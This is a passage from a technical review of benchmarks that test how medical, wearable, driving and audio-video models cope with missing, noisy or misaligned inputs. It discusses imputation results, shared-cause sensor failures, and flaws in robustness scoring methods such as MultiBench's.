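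In a second experiment, Xu and colleagues removed 10% to 50% of each ten-second ECG, either in scattered 50-millisecond packets or in one continuous block of the same total length. They then gave the repaired signals to a program that classifies heart conditions. With scattered packets, many methods, including BRITS, did better than filling the gaps with the average. All methods got worse with continuous blocks. The new transformer still had the lowest squared error, but for diagnosis it did worse than methods that drew nearly flat lines. Xu and colleagues suspect that it made the tallest peaks of each heartbeat too short, which could mislead a classifier more than an obviously empty stretch.

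These masks have realistic shapes but are unrelated to the signals they cover. A strap may slip most often when someone is running and their heart is beating fast, but the benchmark applies the resulting gap to any patient's recording. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their data are therefore missing completely at random. *Missing data imputation techniques for wireless continuous vital signs monitoring* has a related problem because it created gaps only in complete stretches of data, which may under-represent the situations in which real gaps occur.

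### LSM-2 and training with gaps

Xu and colleagues train Google's LSM-2 on data from wearable devices without first filling the gaps. They divide each day into ten-minute patches for each of 26 measurements, or 3,744 patches in all. They mark the real gaps, add artificial ones, and train the model to fill only the artificial ones. For each example, they choose one of three patterns to hide with equal probability: 80% of all patches at random, 50% of the time points across all sensors, or 50% of the measurements for the whole day.

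LSM-2's predecessor, LSM-1, filled real gaps with simple estimates and then learned only from randomly hidden patches. LSM-2's squared error was 33% lower than LSM-1's when 80% of patches were missing at random, 47% lower for ten-minute gaps, and 77% lower when two of the 26 measurements were absent.

The next table shows the results when Xu and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time. Lower errors and higher F1 scores are better.

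| Training method | Error, 80% random patches | Error, 60-minute gap | F1, anxiety | F1, activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.683 | 0.474 |
| Real gaps not marked | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.671 | 0.445 |
| Random patches only | 0.19 | 0.58 | 0.637 | 0.460 |

A model trained only on random patches was slightly better at filling them, but its error on hour-long gaps was 29% higher. Someone who tested only on random patches would have chosen the training method that did worse on hour-long gaps.

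Xu and colleagues also removed whole sensors or parts of the day at test time. Without the motion sensor, the F1 score for recognising activities fell from 0.47 to 0.20 for LSM-2 and from 0.47 to 0.14 for LSM-1. The new training helps, but it can't make up for a missing sensor that the task depends on.

Removing night-time data lowered the score for predicting high blood pressure by 5%, compared with an average of 0.4% for removing morning, afternoon or evening data. Xu and colleagues relate this to medical evidence that night-time signals are especially informative. But their "night" lasts twelve hours and each of the other periods lasts four, so part of the difference may be due to the amount of data removed.

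### How the pattern changes the ranking

*TSI-Bench* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared 28 imputation methods on eight datasets covering air quality, traffic, electricity and intensive care. No method was best throughout. When 10% of the readings were missing as scattered points, linear interpolation beat all 24 neural networks on three of the eight datasets. The readings on either side of a single missing one are a very good guide to its value. On hourly electricity use, linear interpolation had an average error of 0.065, compared with 0.213 for the best network.

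Longer gaps generally led to larger errors and changed which methods were most useful for later predictions. Du and colleagues removed half the readings from a dataset on electrical transformers, filled the gaps with each method, and trained a standard prediction program on the result. The table gives the program's average error, with each method's rank among the 28 in brackets. A "subsequence" is a run of missing steps in one channel, and a "block" also spans neighbouring channels.

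| Imputation method | Scattered points | Subsequences | Blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRITS | 1.177 (11th) | 0.999 (1st) | 0.826 (1st) |
| TimesNet (convolutional network) | 1.127 (2nd) | 1.213 (19th) | 1.064 (7th) |
| CSDI (diffusion model) | 1.136 (3rd) | 1.191 (15th) | 1.202 (20th) |

A benchmark with only scattered missing points would have ranked CSDI above BRITS, even though BRITS was far better at filling blocks. But many of the methods had similar errors, so a small change in error can move a method several places in the ranking. BRITS also did very badly on the long gaps in *PulseImpute*, so its result here doesn't make it a good choice for blocks in general. A heartbeat completes a cycle in about a second, whereas the transformer readings are hourly and change more slowly.

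Recent medical benchmarks have moved towards realistic patterns of missing data. *Benchmarking imputation strategies for missing time-series data in critical care* (Poette, Mouysset and colleagues, 2026) bases its artificial gaps on gaps found in intensive-care records, such as those from disconnected sensors. *Benchmarking imputation methods on real-world clinical time series with simulated spatio-temporal missingness* (Giesa, Zhumagambetov and colleagues, 2026) also tests methods on hospital data with structured gaps.

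### MuteBench

*MuteBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models make medical predictions from incomplete data, whereas imputation benchmarks mostly measure how well a method restores the missing values. It tests models from six research projects on nine datasets with more than 125,000 recordings in total. The tasks include diagnosing heart conditions, identifying sleep stages and predicting deaths in intensive care. Recordings have 2 to 78 channels and 48 to 3,000 time steps.

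The benchmark removes data in two ways, each at two levels. The first removes each channel entirely with a probability of 20% or 50%, but always keeps at least one. The second removes separate blocks from each channel, each covering 5% to 10% of the recording, until 20% or 50% of the channel is missing. Complete data is a fifth condition, which brings the total to 270 combinations of model, dataset and condition. Zheng and colleagues ran each combination three times.

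The models differ mainly in how they combine channels. CLIMB and MIRA process each channel separately, so an absent channel can't distort what the model extracts from the others. ShaSpec separates information the channels share from information specific to each one. Flex-MoE, FuseMoE and Maestro use a "mixture of experts", in which a router sends each input to a few of many small networks. The router may send a damaged input to the wrong networks.

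The table averages the published AUROC scores over the nine datasets, where 0.5 is guessing.

| Model | Complete data | 50% of channels absent | 50% of each channel missing in blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIMB | 0.818 | 0.786 | 0.786 |
| MIRA | 0.810 | 0.767 | 0.786 |
| ShaSpec | 0.799 | 0.780 | 0.784 |
| Flex-MoE | 0.782 | 0.730 | 0.753 |
| FuseMoE | 0.777 | 0.687 | 0.738 |
| Maestro | 0.858 | 0.798 | 0.818 |

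Zheng and colleagues conclude that a model's type predicts robustness better than its size. The mixture-of-experts models were the most fragile when channels disappeared, and one of them had the largest loss in 16 of the 18 combinations of dataset and removal rate. FuseMoE was often the worst despite having about 256 million parameters.

Their other conclusions about design are less well supported. They describe models that process channels separately as the most stable when channels are missing, but ShaSpec lost less on average (0.019, compared with 0.032 for CLIMB and 0.043 for MIRA). ShaSpec is the only model of its type, and MIRA also contains a mixture of experts. Six models are too few to separate the effect of a design from the models' other differences.

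The model whose score drops least isn't necessarily the best choice. Maestro's score dropped more than ShaSpec's in both tests, but Maestro still had the highest average score in each. AUROC measures only how well a model ranks cases, so it can obscure practical problems. On the sleep dataset, blocks covering half of each channel lowered Maestro's AUROC from 0.971 to 0.893, but its F1 score fell from 0.698 to 0.443.

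The training procedure complicates the comparison. Five of the models trained on data with the same kind and amount of damage as the test data. Maestro instead used its own schedule, which gradually removes more channels, up to about 40%. Zheng and colleagues use this limit to explain why Maestro had the largest loss on a wearable dataset when half of the channels were missing. But Maestro also had the largest loss there with blocks, which its schedule didn't include. Its results may therefore show how a model performs on damage it didn't train on, unlike those of the other five.

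Averaged across the models, missing channels did more harm than blocks on seven of the nine datasets. The difference was greatest on the intensive care datasets, where recordings have 48 hourly steps and a block covers only two to five of them. On one of these, MIMIC-IV, removing half of the channels lowered AUROC by an average of 0.065, compared with 0.012 for blocks.

The blocks did relatively little harm, partly because Zheng and colleagues placed them independently in each channel. In a 12-channel ECG with half of every channel missing, the chance that all 12 are missing at a given moment is about 0.5¹², or 1 in 4,096, so at least one channel nearly always has data. The stress dataset WESAD has only two channels, so at the same rate both are missing about a quarter of the time. It was one of the two datasets on which blocks did slightly more harm than absent channels. The benchmark doesn't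 deliberately remove all channels at once, so it doesn't test how the models would perform after a failure such as a flat battery.

Finally, Zheng and colleagues tested whether imputation helps, using three of the models and the ECG dataset PTB-XL. They filled the gaps with a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into a plausible signal in many small steps. Then they trained each prediction model on the repaired data and compared it with one trained with zeros in the gaps. The table shows the change in AUROC when half of the data was missing.

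| Model | Absent channels | Blocks |
|---|---|---|
| CLIMB | −0.007 | +0.014 |
| Flex-MoE | −0.028 | +0.038 |
| ShaSpec | −0.021 | +0.001 |

In a channel with missing blocks, the diffusion model could use the heartbeats on either side of each gap. Flex-MoE gained the most, probably because its router is sensitive to damaged inputs, but it still scored only 0.744, compared with 0.772 on complete data. ShaSpec's gain was too small to mean much.

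When a whole channel is absent, it has no surrounding heartbeats to work from, and the diffusion model had no guidance from the other channels, so the signal it produced was fabricated. A prediction model can at least use a row of zeros as a sign that the channel is missing, whereas a fabricated heartbeat looks like a real measurement.

Some missing ECG channels can still be restored despite this result. The channels, called leads, are different views of the same heart, and some can be calculated from others. Lead III is by definition lead II minus lead I, so if only lead III is missing, subtraction restores it exactly. But real faults can affect several leads at once. Leads I and II both depend on the right-arm electrode, so if it comes off, both fail, and lead III alone can't restore either of them.

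## Imperfections that strike several inputs at once

Different kinds of input can share a weakness, just as two ECG leads can share an electrode. Much of the research on this concerns self-driving cars, many of which carry both cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distances by timing reflected laser pulses. Engineers combine the two hoping that one will work when the other fails, but heavy snow can degrade both.

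### Shared causes

| Cause | Effect on a car's sensors |
|---|---|
| Darkness | All the cameras produce dark, noisy pictures, while lidar supplies its own light and keeps working |
| Rain or snow | Drops and flakes obscure the camera's view and scatter the laser pulses |
| Vibration | Pictures blur and lidar points jitter, and the mountings may slowly shift |
| Shared clock | A sensor that loses contact with the clock attaches the wrong times to its readings |
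| Shared power supply | All the sensors stop together |
| Shared network link | Pictures and lidar scans arrive late or not at all |

Some of these causes can also do partial damage. For example, *MetaBEV* (2023) lists a limited power supply among the reasons a lidar may lose some of its beams. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sorts camera, lidar and radar faults by origin into hardware, environmental, calibration, software and "synergistic" faults, the last of which covers combinations of causes.

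A shared cause can damage several inputs (joint corruption), prevent several from arriving (joint loss), or leave each input intact but no longer matched to the others in time or position (misalignment). If a lidar scan is a tenth of a second older than the camera image, a car approaching at a relative speed of 30 metres a second appears 3 metres farther away in the scan. If the lidar has turned by 1 degree on its mounting, a pedestrian 50 metres away appears about 0.87 metres to one side (50 × tan 1°).

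Checking each sensor separately can miss misalignment, because each recording looks normal by itself. A noise model with a separate rule for each modality can't describe misalignment either, since the error is in how the recordings are paired. A shared clock that runs slow doesn't misalign the sensors with each other, because all their times are wrong by the same amount.

### The odds of both failing

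Suppose a camera and a lidar are each unusable 10% of the time. If they fail independently, both are unusable at once 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time.

Now suppose that a shared cause, such as snow, is present 8% of the time and always disables both. It accounts for 8 of each sensor's 10 percentage points, and separate faults account for the other 2. The separate faults occur during the remaining 92% of the time, so each sensor then fails with probability 0.02 ÷ 0.92, or 2.2%. If these faults are independent of each other,

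P(both fail) = 0.08 + 0.92 × (0.02 ÷ 0.92)² = 0.0804.

| | Independent failures | Shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Both sensors work | 81% | 88.0% |
| Only one works | 18% | 3.9% |
| Neither works | 1% | 8.0% |

Each sensor is as reliable as before, but both now fail at the same time eight times as often. When the camera fails, the lidar still works 90% of the time with independent failures, but only 20% of the time with the shared cause. Fusion improves safety mainly when one sensor has failed and the other still works, and a test with independent failures contains far too many of these cases.

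The error can be larger when failures are rare. If each sensor is unusable 0.01% of the time and a shared cause accounts for 1% of that time, both fail about one millionth of the time. Multiplying the separate rates gives one hundred-millionth, which is 100 times too low. Reliability engineers call the shared fraction of failures the beta factor.

Some safety arguments multiply the failure rates of separate sensing channels. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives p² as the probability that a car's two independent sensing channels both fail, when each fails with probability p. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) assumes only approximate independence. It acknowledges that fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but argues that the two sensors make different mistakes. A camera might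 miss an object, while lidar might detect a "ghost" where airborne particles reflect its pulses.

This is a fair point about some mistakes, since a ghost doesn't necessarily hide a real pedestrian. But fog also shortens lidar's range, so both sensors may miss someone far away. The programs that interpret the data can share weaknesses too. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) concludes that engineers can't assume neural networks' errors are independent, even when the networks use different data, though its findings don't directly cover cameras and lidar.

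Lidar that is working well can make up for a camera's faults. In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), lidar compensated for slight camera faults such as dust, mist and ice, so they seldom led to safety violations in the Apollo driving system. However, weather that leaves mist or ice on a camera may well affect the lidar too.

### Damaging sound and pictures together

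In *AVROBUSTBENCH*, Maharana, Kushwaha and colleagues (2025) tested models that recognise events from video and sound. They damaged test clips from the AudioSet, VGGSound, Kinetics-Sounds and Epic-Kitchens datasets. The first three contain thousands of clips of about 10 seconds, and the last has 205 kitchen videos averaging 7.4 minutes.

The benchmark has 15 corruptions at five severity levels, or 75 in total, and each affects both the picture and the sound. The "rain" corruption adds bluish drops to the picture and a recording of hard rain to the sound. "Smoke" combines a grey haze with alarms and sirens, and "concert" combines changes in brightness with loud music. For most corruptions, the signal-to-noise ratio of the sound falls from 40 dB at the lowest severity to 0 dB at the highest.

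The table shows CAV-MAE's average accuracy across the 15 corruptions at the highest severity. CAV-MAE is a model that combines sound with a single video frame.

| Dataset | Clean | Video damaged | Sound damaged | Both damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGSound | 65.5% | 56.0% | 50.5% | 35.5% |
| Kinetics-Sounds | 88.1% | 75.5% | 81.0% | 58.2% |

Damaging both inputs at once caused a larger loss than the sum of the losses from damaging each alone. The joint loss was 30 points on both datasets, while the separate losses add up to 19.7 points on Kinetics-Sounds and 24.5 on VGGSound. One would expect this if the intact input had been partly making up for the damaged one.

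Performance also fell on other tasks. A program that separates the sounds of musical instruments had a signal-to-distortion ratio of 11.7 dB on clean videos and 0.2 dB on damaged ones. At 0.2 dB, the errors in the output are about as strong as the sound the program was meant to extract.

These results measure how much performance drops when both inputs are damaged, but they don't isolate the effect of a shared cause. That would also require tests on mismatched pairs, such as rain in the picture with a siren in the sound. Some of the matched pairs are also unrealistic. The five "digital" corruptions, such as Gaussian noise in both inputs, did the most harm, although it is hard to think of an everyday event that would cause them in a camera and a microphone together. CAV-MAE's accuracy on VGGSound averaged 21.5% under these corruptions, compared with 40.4% under the environmental ones and 45.8%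 under those related to human activity.

Maharana and colleagues also tried test-time adaptation, which updates a model's parameters as unlabelled test examples arrive. The table shows CAV-MAE's accuracy with several of these methods.

| Method | VGGSound, both damaged | Kinetics-Sounds, both damaged |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 35.5% | 58.2% |
| TENT | 19.1% | 58.3% |
| SAR | 26.1% | 43.6% |
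| SuMi | 35.6% | 60.9% |
| READ | 38.7% | 62.3% |
| EATA | 43.0% | 61.2% |
| AV2C | 44.1% | 62.3% |

TENT adjusts the model to make its predictions more confident, which is risky when many of them are wrong. With Gaussian noise in both inputs, it lowered accuracy on VGGSound from 20.4% to 1.0%. EATA reduces this risk by giving less weight to examples with uncertain predictions. Maharana and colleagues' method, AV2C, takes the same approach but adjusts the parts of the model that combine sound and video. Its accuracy was only about one point higher than EATA's, and on VGGSound it was still 21 points below the result on clean clips.

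On VGGSound, READ raised accuracy by an average of 3.2 points when both inputs were damaged and 2.8 when only the sound was, but lowered it by 0.9 when only the video was. These averages don't clearly support the claim by Maharana and colleagues that READ works well when one input is damaged, because it can rely on the cleaner one, and less well when both are. But READ was unreliable when both were damaged. With the "underwater" corruption, for example, accuracy fell from 42.2% to 25.7%.

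### Cameras, lidar and misalignment

In *MultiCorrupt*, Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested five programs that use cameras and lidar to locate objects such as cars and pedestrians in three dimensions. They applied ten corruptions at three severity levels to nuScenes, a dataset of real drives. Five of the corruptions affect both sensors. The fog corruption comes closest to modelling a shared cause, because one visibility setting (300, 150 or 50 metres) determines the damage to both the camera images and the lidar scans.

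To simulate misalignment in time, they gave each frame a 20%, 40% or 60% chance of being replaced with a frozen one. To simulate misalignment in position, they rotated one sensor's data by 1 to 3 degrees relative to the other's in a similar share of cases. The table shows the average loss across the five programs as a percentage of their scores on clean data.

| Corruption | Sensors affected | Score lost |
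|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Cameras | 4% |
| Missing camera frames | Cameras | 5% |
| Motion blur | Both | 16% |
| Snow | Both | 22% |
| Misalignment in time | Both | 23% |
| Misalignment in position | Both | 27% |
| Fog | Both | 27% |
| Fewer lidar beams | Lidar | 31% |

Missing camera frames did little harm, evidently because these programs depend mostly on lidar. Frozen frames did over four times as much harm at the same three probabilities. A program can ignore a missing frame more easily than a frozen one, which still looks valid.

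Part of the loss from frozen frames occurs because lidar scans freeze too, and an old scan gives out-of-date positions even to a program that uses no camera. Isolating the loss caused by the mismatch between camera and lidar would require a comparison with lidar-only programs.

The most robust program, CMT, kept 86.5% of its score on average and had the smallest losses from both kinds of misalignment. It had trained on examples with randomly missing sensors. This suggests that such training, known as modality dropout, can help with faults other than missing inputs, but Beemelmanns and colleagues caution that the benefit may not carry over to other designs. BEVFusion uses the sensors' assumed positions early in its calculations to match pictures with lidar points, and it lost 29.5% of its score when those positions were wrong.

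Training can also prepare a program for misalignment more directly. *Leveraging Uncertainties for Deep Multi-modal Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2020) used random sampling during training, then imitated timing errors by shifting the lidar points by random distances. At the same level of shift, the sampling improved detection by up to nearly 20 percentage points over training without it. These shifts only roughly imitate a delay, which would displace an oncoming car more than a parked one.

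Several newer benchmarks include more joint failures. *MSC-Bench* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) keeps the five joint corruptions from MultiCorrupt and adds every pairing of two camera faults with three lidar faults, such as lost camera frames with incomplete lidar readings. In its tests, either of these faults alone had little effect on object detection, but the two together impaired it substantially. Snow lowered the accuracy scores of four programs that map lanes and kerbs from 62.5–74.3 to 19–24.

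The pairings test the effect of two simultaneous faults but don't include a cause that would make them occur together. *What Really Matters for Robust Multi-Sensor HD Map Construction?* (2025) uses a similar design, with 13 corruptions, nine of which affect both sensors. The toolkit by Possenti and colleagues extends the idea to radar, with 94 fault simulations that can run in bursts over consecutive frames. Engineers can use it to create joint failures, but it comes with visual examples rather than a ranking of programs.

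Scores from different driving benchmarks aren't directly comparable. *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) points out that the benchmarks differ in their corruption recipes, severity levels and scoring programs, so it bases its claims only on comparisons run for the paper.

### Missing, partly missing and noisy inputs

Liao, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Multi-modal Semantic Segmentation under Sensor Failures*, tested five models that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. The data come from a driving simulator and have four inputs: colour images, depth images, lidar and an event camera, which records changes in brightness. The benchmark separates three conditions:

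- An entirely missing modality consists only of zeros.
- A randomly missing modality has zeros in 25%, 50% or 75% of its data.
- In the noisy condition, all four inputs have salt-and-pepper noise, and all except the event camera also have Gaussian noise.

The score measures how well the predicted regions overlap with the true ones, from 0 to 100. MAGIC++, one of the strongest models, scored 67.3 with all its inputs, 58.3 without colour and 41.2 without depth. With both missing, it scored only 2.2, so the remaining inputs, lidar and the event camera, were almost useless by themselves. Losing even a quarter of the data from both colour and depth cut its score to 33.3.

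In Liao and colleagues' results, another model, CMNeXt, lost 15 points without colour and 43 without depth, yet they conclude that it depends too much on colour.

Noise changed the ranking. CMNeXt had the best score at the lowest noise level (35.2) and the worst at the highest (2.3). The test corrupts several inputs at once, but the noise doesn't imitate an event such as fog, which would affect each input differently.

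To estimate average performance, Liao and colleagues assume that each input fails independently with probability p. A particular combination of k failures among n inputs then has the probability

pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

With p = 0.1, MAGIC++ has an expected score of 63.5. If a shared cause instead accounts for 8 of the 10 percentage points for both colour and depth, as in the camera and lidar example, the expected score is 61.4. The average falls by only 2 points, but the model produces nearly useless output 8% of the time instead of 1%.

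The calculation and the masks in MissBench also both leave out the case in which every input fails, which can make shared failures look harmless. Suppose that a detector finds 95% of pedestrians when both camera and lidar work, 85% when only one works and none when both fail. With the probabilities from the earlier table, it finds 92% of pedestrians if failures are independent and 87% if they have a shared cause. If a test leaves out the cases in which both sensors fail, the detector scores 93.2% with independent failures and 94.6% with shared ones, even though it misses more pedestrians when failures are shared.

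### Unequal missing rates

In MissBench, Pham and colleagues compared equal missing rates with unequal ones that had the same nominal average. The table shows the average accuracy of six methods at classifying opinions in the CMU-MOSI videos as positive or negative.

| Average rate | Equal rates | Unequal rates | Unequal rates for sound, video and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 68.7% | 61.6% | 10%, 20%, 60% |
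| 50% | 64.3% | 56.2% | 20%, 50%, 80% |
| 70% | 57.0% | 54.2% | 40%, 80%, 90% |

Accuracy fell when the inputs had unequal missing rates, but text always had the highest rate and is often the most useful input for judging sentiment. The models may have done worse because they lost their best input more often, rather than because the rates were unequal. Giving text the lowest rate would help separate these explanations. On IEMOCAP, an emotion recognition dataset, the drop at the 30% rate was smaller, from 70.8% to 68.1%.

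Because total loss is excluded, the actual averages also don't quite match. At the nominal 70% rate, the mask formula gives an average of 54% missing with equal rates and 58% with unequal ones.

Pham and colleagues also introduce an index of how evenly the modalities contribute to a model's predictions. They describe 1 as perfectly balanced and 0 as dominated by one modality, but their printed formula reverses this scale, so the index values are hard to interpret.

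### Real rates of joint failure

A realistic benchmark would need field data on how often inputs fail together, which these benchmarks don't include. Liao and colleagues assume failure rates of 5%, 10% and 20%, and Pham and colleagues also choose their rates. The main scores in MultiCorrupt and AVRobustBench give every corruption type equal weight, as ImageNet-C does. Car makers may have unpublished records of how often cameras and lidar fail together.

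Knowing how often each sensor fails doesn't tell us how often they fail together. If a camera and a lidar each fail 10% of the time, the joint rate could be anything from 0%, if their failures never overlap, to 10%, if they always do.

Wearable devices provide better evidence about joint loss because the gaps are visible in their recordings, as in the smartwatch data that Goodman and colleagues studied. Joint corruption and misalignment are harder to count because the readings still arrive, and someone has to decide which are unusable.

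Measuring the joint rate for a car would require logs of when each sensor is unusable, covering many separate episodes of bad conditions. Ten hours of snow at ten frames a second produce 360,000 frames, but they may all come from two or three storms. If storms arrive independently, even a count of ten storms has a typical error of about 32% (1 ÷ √10). The rate would also differ between a snowy city and a dry one. Liao and colleagues publish a score for each of the 15 combinations of working inputs, so anyone with local failure rates could recalculate the average, excluding the case where every input fails.

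## Turning the noise models into a robustness benchmark

Turning a noise model into a benchmark requires deciding how severe the noise should be, how to score the tested models and how to combine the results. These choices can change which model looks most robust. MultiBench is a useful first example because it applies one procedure to ten modalities.

### MultiBench's protocol

Liang and colleagues train each model on clean data and corrupt only the test data. This keeps models from being trained on the test corruptions, but the results may not apply to products whose developers deliberately train on noisy data.

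For a dataset with M modalities, Liang and colleagues create one series of test sets per modality, in which noise increases in that modality alone, and one series in which it increases in all of them together. The CMU-MOSI opinion videos have three modalities (text, sound and pictures), so they get four series. Datasets that pair an image with a text get only two, because the researchers see no shared dimension, such as time, along which both could fail together. For each series, they plot accuracy against noise severity, from 0 for no noise to 1 for complete noise.

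| Modality | Tests |
|---|---|
| Text | Neighbouring-key typos; repeated, omitted or swapped letters; words with shuffled middles |
| Images | Gaussian, salt-and-pepper and periodic noise; greyscale, low contrast, inverted colours and other colour errors; flips, crops, shifts and rotations of 20 to 40 degrees |
| Video | The image tests on each frame; dropped frames, singly or in runs |
| Audio, time series and optical flow (apparent motion between frames) | White Gaussian noise; dropped time steps, singly or in runs |
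| Force and position sensors on robots | The time-series tests, applied at a higher frequency |
| Tables | Missing or swapped entries |
| Sets, such as the elements on an app's screen | Missing elements; Gaussian noise |

Five further tests cover several modalities:

- Correlated noise adds each modality's own kind of noise to all of them.
- Correlated drop removes data from all of them.
- Temporal drop removes the same random time steps from all of them.
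- Structured temporal drop removes the same run of consecutive steps.
- Missing modality removes one modality entirely.

The missing modality test doesn't make any two modalities fail together, so only the other four imitate a common-cause failure.

### Two scores from one curve

MultiBench condenses each curve into two numbers, which Liang and colleagues adapted from a 2020 study of image classifiers by Taori and colleagues. Let A(s) be a model's accuracy at severity s and B(s) the accuracy of a baseline. The baseline is late fusion, a simple method that processes each modality separately and then joins the resulting features. The scores are

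relative robustness = ∫ [A(s) − B(s)] ds

effective robustness = ∫ [A(s) − (B(s) + A(0) − B(0))] ds,

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. Relative robustness is the area between the two curves. Effective robustness is the same area after moving the baseline's curve up or down so that both start at the same clean accuracy.

The table works through an example with three severity levels.

| | Severity 0 | Severity 0.5 | Severity 1 |
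|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Baseline | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Model minus baseline | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Baseline raised by 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Model minus raised baseline | 0 | −0.01 | −0.05 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives

relative robustness = 0.5 × (0.05 + 0.04) ÷ 2 + 0.5 × (0.04 + 0) ÷ 2 = +0.0325

effective robustness = 0.5 × (0 − 0.01) ÷ 2 + 0.5 × (−0.01 − 0.05) ÷ 2 = −0.0175.

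The positive score means the model was more accurate than the baseline, by 3.25 points on average over the whole range. The negative score means it lost accuracy faster, falling by 30 points while the baseline fell by 25. The model is still the better choice for a product, since it is never less accurate than the baseline. The negative score matters more to a researcher who wants to know whether the model's design resists noise or the model merely starts out more accurate.

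The second score adds less information than it seems to. Because the shift is constant and the range has length 1,

effective robustness = relative robustness − [A(0) − B(0)],

which here is 0.0325 − 0.05. Anyone who knows the relative robustness and the two clean accuracies can work out the effective robustness without looking at the curves.

The constant shift is also unfair to accurate models. If the questions in the example have two equally common answers, guessing would achieve 0.50, and no model could do better on inputs that contain only noise. The raised baseline for those inputs is 0.55, so the model is penalized for missing a score that no model could reach. Taori and colleagues avoided this by fitting a trend through the clean and noisy accuracies of many models, which shows what a model with a given clean accuracy usually achieves on noisy data.

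### What MultiBench found

Among the methods that Liang and colleagues tested, those with higher clean accuracy tended to have higher relative robustness but lower effective robustness. Several accurate methods, including the sequence transformer MulT, lost accuracy quickly as noise increased. Very few methods had positive scores on both measures. Part of this trade-off comes from the formula for effective robustness, which subtracts the model's lead in clean accuracy.

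The size of the trade-off is hard to judge because, before averaging over datasets, Liang and colleagues rescaled each score so that the worst method got 0 and the best got 1. A dataset on which all the methods were nearly equal therefore counts as much as one on which they differed widely.

Results for individual datasets, such as ENRICO, are easier to interpret. ENRICO contains 1,460 Android app screens in 20 design categories, each with a screenshot and a set of screen elements. On clean data, the best single-modality model was 47.0% accurate, and the best method that used both modalities was 51.0% accurate. At the highest noise levels, accuracy ranged from 5% to 40%. Guessing among 20 equally common categories would give 5%. Late fusion stayed stable when the screenshot was noisy, and Liang and colleagues infer that it had learned to rely on the screen elements.

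In MM-IMDB, models identify a film's genres from its poster and a text. Methods that combined the two coped better with damaged posters than with damaged text. Liang and colleagues suggest that these methods overfit to the text, the more informative modality, but a simpler explanation is that damaging the text removes more useful information. On clean data, late fusion had an average F1 score of 49.2 across genres, compared with 45.6 for text alone and 25.3 for the poster alone, so even a model that used both inputs well would lose far more without the text than without the poster.

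### How well the tests match their aim

Liang and colleagues wanted tests that reflect the real noise of each modality. The text tests come closest, with errors based on keyboard layout and fast typing. The audio tests are much less realistic because they consist of white Gaussian noise and dropped time steps, with no echo, competing voices or telephone codecs. One of the benchmark's datasets, AV-MNIST, already mixes recordings of everyday sounds into spoken digits. Liang and colleagues say this inspired further robustness tests, but their list of audio tests includes no recorded background noise.

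The image tests have no blur or compression, which are among the most common faults in photographs. They include inverted colours, which a working camera doesn't produce, and mirror images, which can make a handwritten 2 in AV-MNIST look like a 5.

Severity also means different things in different tests. For typos, it is the probability of replacing each letter; for flips, the probability of flipping the whole picture; and for audio, the standard deviation of the added noise. The table shows what a severity of 0.5 does in each case, assuming speech with an average power of 0.01.

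| Test | Effect of severity 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Typos | 97% of five-letter words contain an error (1 − 0.5⁵) |
| Mirror images | Half of the pictures are untouched and the rest are mirrored |
| White noise in audio | The signal-to-noise ratio is −14 dB, so the noise is 25 times as powerful as the speech |

The noise scales for text, pictures and sound are unrelated, so a graph with these three curves would only appear to compare them at equal severity. The effect of a given noise setting also depends on the units. Gaussian noise with a variance of 1 is invisible in a picture with brightness values from 0 to 255, but overwhelms one with values from 0 to 1.

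Averaging over the whole range from 0 to 1 gives a lot of weight to damage that rarely occurs. In the worked example, the upper half of the range contributes −0.015 to the total effective robustness of −0.0175. If real noise never exceeded 0.5, the model would be almost as resistant as the baseline.

### Damaging recordings instead of features

Yuan and colleagues criticise MultiBench for treating video as a time series of extracted features and ignoring damage to the raw video. Their toolkit, OpenVNA, can add faults to both the features and the raw video. The raw video faults include blur, black boxes over part of the picture, echo, and background sounds recorded in places like parks and restaurants. Users choose when each fault starts and ends.

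Each type of noise has its own severity range. For example, the width of the blur goes from 0 to 10, and the amplitude of white noise from 0 to 0.1. The score is the area under the accuracy curve over that range. The published figures look like ordinary accuracies, so they are evidently averages over the range.

Yuan and colleagues tested five methods on Chinese opinion videos, first with ordinary training and then with training on examples with random features replaced by zeros. The table shows averages of their published accuracies for judging whether an opinion is positive or negative.

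| Damage in the test | Ordinary training | Training with dropped features |
|---|---|---|
| Features dropped at random | 63.7% | 66.4% |
| Features dropped in runs | 65.1% | 67.2% |
| White noise in the sound | 61.4% | 62.9% |
| Park noise in the sound | 61.1% | 62.2% |
| Blurred video | 76.9% | 76.5% |
| Impulse noise in the video | 76.8% | 76.5% |

They conclude that this training can help even with unfamiliar noise. It helped about half as much with noisy sound as with dropped features, but accuracy on damaged video fell slightly. A benchmark that only dropped features would not have shown this difference.

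The gap between noisy sound and damaged video depends partly on the ranges Yuan and colleagues chose for each. Noisy sound also causes errors in the transcript, which probably widens the gap.

Benchmarks that cover fewer modalities can describe the damage in more detail, as MulTypo does for typing, Saxena and colleagues for images, MuteBench for medical signals, and AVRobustBench for sound with video. But simple tests are still common. *Self-Captioning Multimodal Interaction Tuning* (2026) adds Gaussian, shot and impulse noise to images and random character edits to text, one modality at a time and at five severity levels each.

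### Scoring the loss

Qiu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Multimodal Image-Text Models under Distribution Shift*, tested 12 models on five tasks, such as finding the picture that matches a caption. They used 17 image corruptions, most of them from ImageNet-C, and 16 text corruptions, from typos to rewriting a sentence in the passive voice. Their score is the share of the clean result that a model loses:

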